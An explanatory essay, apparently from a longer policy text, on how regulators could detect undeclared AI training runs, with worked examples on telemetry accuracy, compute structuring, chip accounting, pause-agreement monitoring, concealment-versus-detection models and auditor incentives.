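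Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, it was 95% accurate across ten types of model. But those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested such software against users who try to disguise their work.

Software that detects undeclared training runs with 95% accuracy may still not be accurate enough for an agency to act on. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags an average of 9.5 hidden runs and 49.5 innocent jobs, so only 16% of its flags are correct. In the running example, an inspection costs 1 and a catch is worth 5, so inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 20% of inspections find a violation, and the agency would ignore the software. If other information, such as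 customers' identities, cleared half of the flagged innocent jobs, 28% of the remaining flags would be correct and inspecting would be worthwhile.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes a cloud tenant, who rents chips and hides training from the provider, from a hardware operator, who owns the chips and hides training from a regulator. The operator is in theory harder to monitor, but both face the same physical problem. Training includes a step that takes about twice as many operations as running the model, so it uses more energy. Hiding it therefore puts a burden on the evader that cannot be fully avoided, whereas the simplest models made enforcement look useless by assuming that hiding carried no burden.

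### Split and scattered training runs

Some evaders may divide a training run among several cloud providers so that none sees a total above the threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after structuring, the practice of splitting cash deposits. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, derive a possible detection method from what cloud providers can realistically observe. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), detection is likely to be difficult unless providers share information with each other. The two views are compatible if sharing is possible. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* adds that any such defence fails if the providers can't recognise training on their own machines.

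The effect of splitting a training run among providers depends on what the agency does when it discovers only part of the run. A run might be split equally among four providers, each with a 50% chance of recognising its part as training. If the agency acts only when the recognised parts add up to the full run, all four providers must recognise their parts, and the chance of detection is 6%. If one recognised part is enough to make the agency examine the customer's other accounts, the chance is 94%, so splitting the run makes detection more likely than leaving it whole. The calculation assumes that the providers' mistakes are independent, but the same disguise might well fool all four.

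Developers can also train models on hardware spread across many sites. Compute rules often assume that the largest models need big, visible clusters of chips, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that newer algorithms may weaken that assumption. Countermeasures that do not rely on spotting one large site include tracking chips, examining company accounts, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

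Whistleblowing may work better against a scattered operation, because more people have to know about it. If each of 50 people has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. CNAS proposes a programme to reward people who report export violations, similar to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

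### Hidden data centres and chip accounting

A large hidden data centre still needs power and gives off heat. Infrared imaging can reveal undeclared sites, according to Ansari, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study measures how often a search based on power use would raise false alarms.

A regulator could instead look for missing chips by taking the number manufactured and subtracting those in known data centres and those scrapped. The difference is the most that hidden sites could contain. The count has to be very precise. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about 3% of the world's stock, so an inventory with a 3% error could overlook that much computing power.

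At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s, less than 0.02% of the world's stock, for three months. Chip accounting can limit the size of a hidden programme, but it could not rule out a single run just above the EU's threshold.

Counting operations on the chip would be more direct, but no one has a working prototype that is secure enough. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the feature. He also argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear safeguards use this standard, which works only if inspectors visit often enough to find the evidence.

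### When detection comes too late

A fine afterwards is useless for some violations. If one country could gain a decisive lead by secretly breaking an agreement to pause AI development, the other has to detect the violation while it can still respond. The economist Gan (2026) models such an agreement in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a follower six months behind the leader.

Each country chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. The payoffs are the same for both:

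- If both pause, each gets 2.5.
- If one advances undetected while the other pauses, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6.
- If both advance, each gets 1.0.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

Monitoring changes this by giving a cheated country the chance to restart its own programme. If monitoring would expose a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond, the chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught in time gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. Honest compliance is at least as good as cheating if

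m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

Each country must also be willing to accept the monitoring, which lowers its payoff by 27m. Since a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two conditions mean that the agreement is possible only if w is at least 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so catching up would take less time later. The table shows how this ends the agreement.

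| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Most that either country would pay for (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The agreement can last only until month 18.9, although the gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

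The evader in Gan's model knows the rate of monitoring and how the other side will respond, and it cheats whenever it would gain by doing so. But it cannot spend money on concealment. If it could hide half of the evidence at no cost, the countries would need twice as much monitoring, 0.064 at the start. That is more than either would pay for, so there would be no agreement. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could restart the race.

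At the minimum level of monitoring, complying and cheating are equally attractive, so the result depends on countries choosing to comply when they are indifferent. More monitoring easily fixes this early in the pause, when the countries would accept more than the minimum, but not near month 18.9. Deterrence also gives weak protection, because at the minimum a country that cheated anyway would escape timely detection 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take a monitoring rate of 0.19 at the start, more than three times what either country would accept.

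Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument, and the dates depend heavily on them. The pause is modeled on a published scenario that gives a race a much higher risk of catastrophe than the game does. With that scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a dangerous race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The agreement would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even with these changes, the time left to respond shrinks while computing power grows, so a fixed inspection schedule becomes less adequate each month.

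### Concealment and detection as rival technologies

Gan holds monitoring technology constant. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a contest in which both hiding and detection improve. Their subject is secret nuclear weapons programmes, which AI might make easier to conceal. An index P measures the technology available for hiding and D the technology for detecting. The chance of detection is

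0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D))).

It never falls below 10%, because some trace may always remain. P starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards 120, while D starts at 50 and rises in steps. Secret attempts to build a weapon occur at an average rate of 0.05 a year. In a second version, the rate can rise up to fourfold once P is far ahead.

The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. With "early upgrades", detection has three large improvements, the first after one year, instead of two smaller ones after three and seven years.

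| Time for hiding technology to double | Usual upgrades | Early upgrades | Usual upgrades, attempts rise | Early upgrades, attempts rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Early investment in detection almost removes the risk when hiding technology improves slowly, but makes little difference when that technology improves very fast and the attempt rate stays fixed. Allison and Herzog conclude that when improvement is fast, governments would do better to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting the weapon.

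The numbers behind this conclusion are fragile. The formula gives a 98% chance of detection when D is 10 points ahead and 12% when it is 10 points behind, so the result depends almost entirely on the year in which the curves cross. With a fixed attempt rate, the expected number of undetected attempts cannot exceed 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the 0.40 in the fast case is close to the maximum. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases, but their own formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

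The evaders in this model are also less strategic than Gan's. In the first version, they attempt a breakout at the same rate however likely detection is, which is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy again. In the second, they try more often when hiding becomes easier. In both versions, hiding takes no resources and does not improve in response to a new detector, while detectors improve on a fixed schedule. The model is therefore better at showing what happens if one technology outpaces the other than at explaining why it would. Applying it to hidden AI training would require separate estimates of the hiding and detection curves.

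### More possible violators as costs fall

Falling costs can also weaken a rule, even if evaders get no better at hiding. Once a leading developer has demonstrated an AI capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to acquire the capability, and the number who want it rises further above the number the authorities would tolerate.

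Suppose 100 organisations value a restricted capability at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100 million euros. The cost of acquiring it halves every year, and the agency can inspect ten organisations a year.

| Year | Cost (millions of euros) | Organisations with a reason to acquire it | Share the agency can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 17% |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 13% |
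| 4 | 10 | 90 | 11% |

If the deterrence threshold is 25%, the agency can deter everyone in the first year but not in the second. An export control that doubled the cost would delay each row of the table by one year. The delay would be shorter if costs were falling faster. The agency could use the extra time to hire inspectors or to find checks that cost less per organisation.

The example assumes all the organisations are equally able to evade. The newcomers may be smaller and less skilled at hiding than the first few, which would make each of them easier to catch. They may also be harder to identify, because a regulator can name the few companies that train the largest models but not everyone who might copy them a few years later.

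### Outside auditors

An agency with too few inspectors could require developers to hire outside auditors. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, an auditor that reports a serious problem may lose its client, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose reporting a violation would cost an auditor a contract worth 5, and hiding it would cost 50 in penalties and lost business if someone found out. The auditor does better by reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 5/50, or 10%.

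Someone therefore has to check the auditors. If a public agency re-examined a random 15% of the companies that had received clean reports, and always found what the auditor had left out, the auditor would lose 7.5 on average by keeping quiet and would do better to report honestly. Random re-examination resembles the remedy Agarwal and colleagues proposed for their silent auditor. An agency could also choose the auditors itself or pay them from a common fund, so that a critical report would not put an auditor's next contract at risk.
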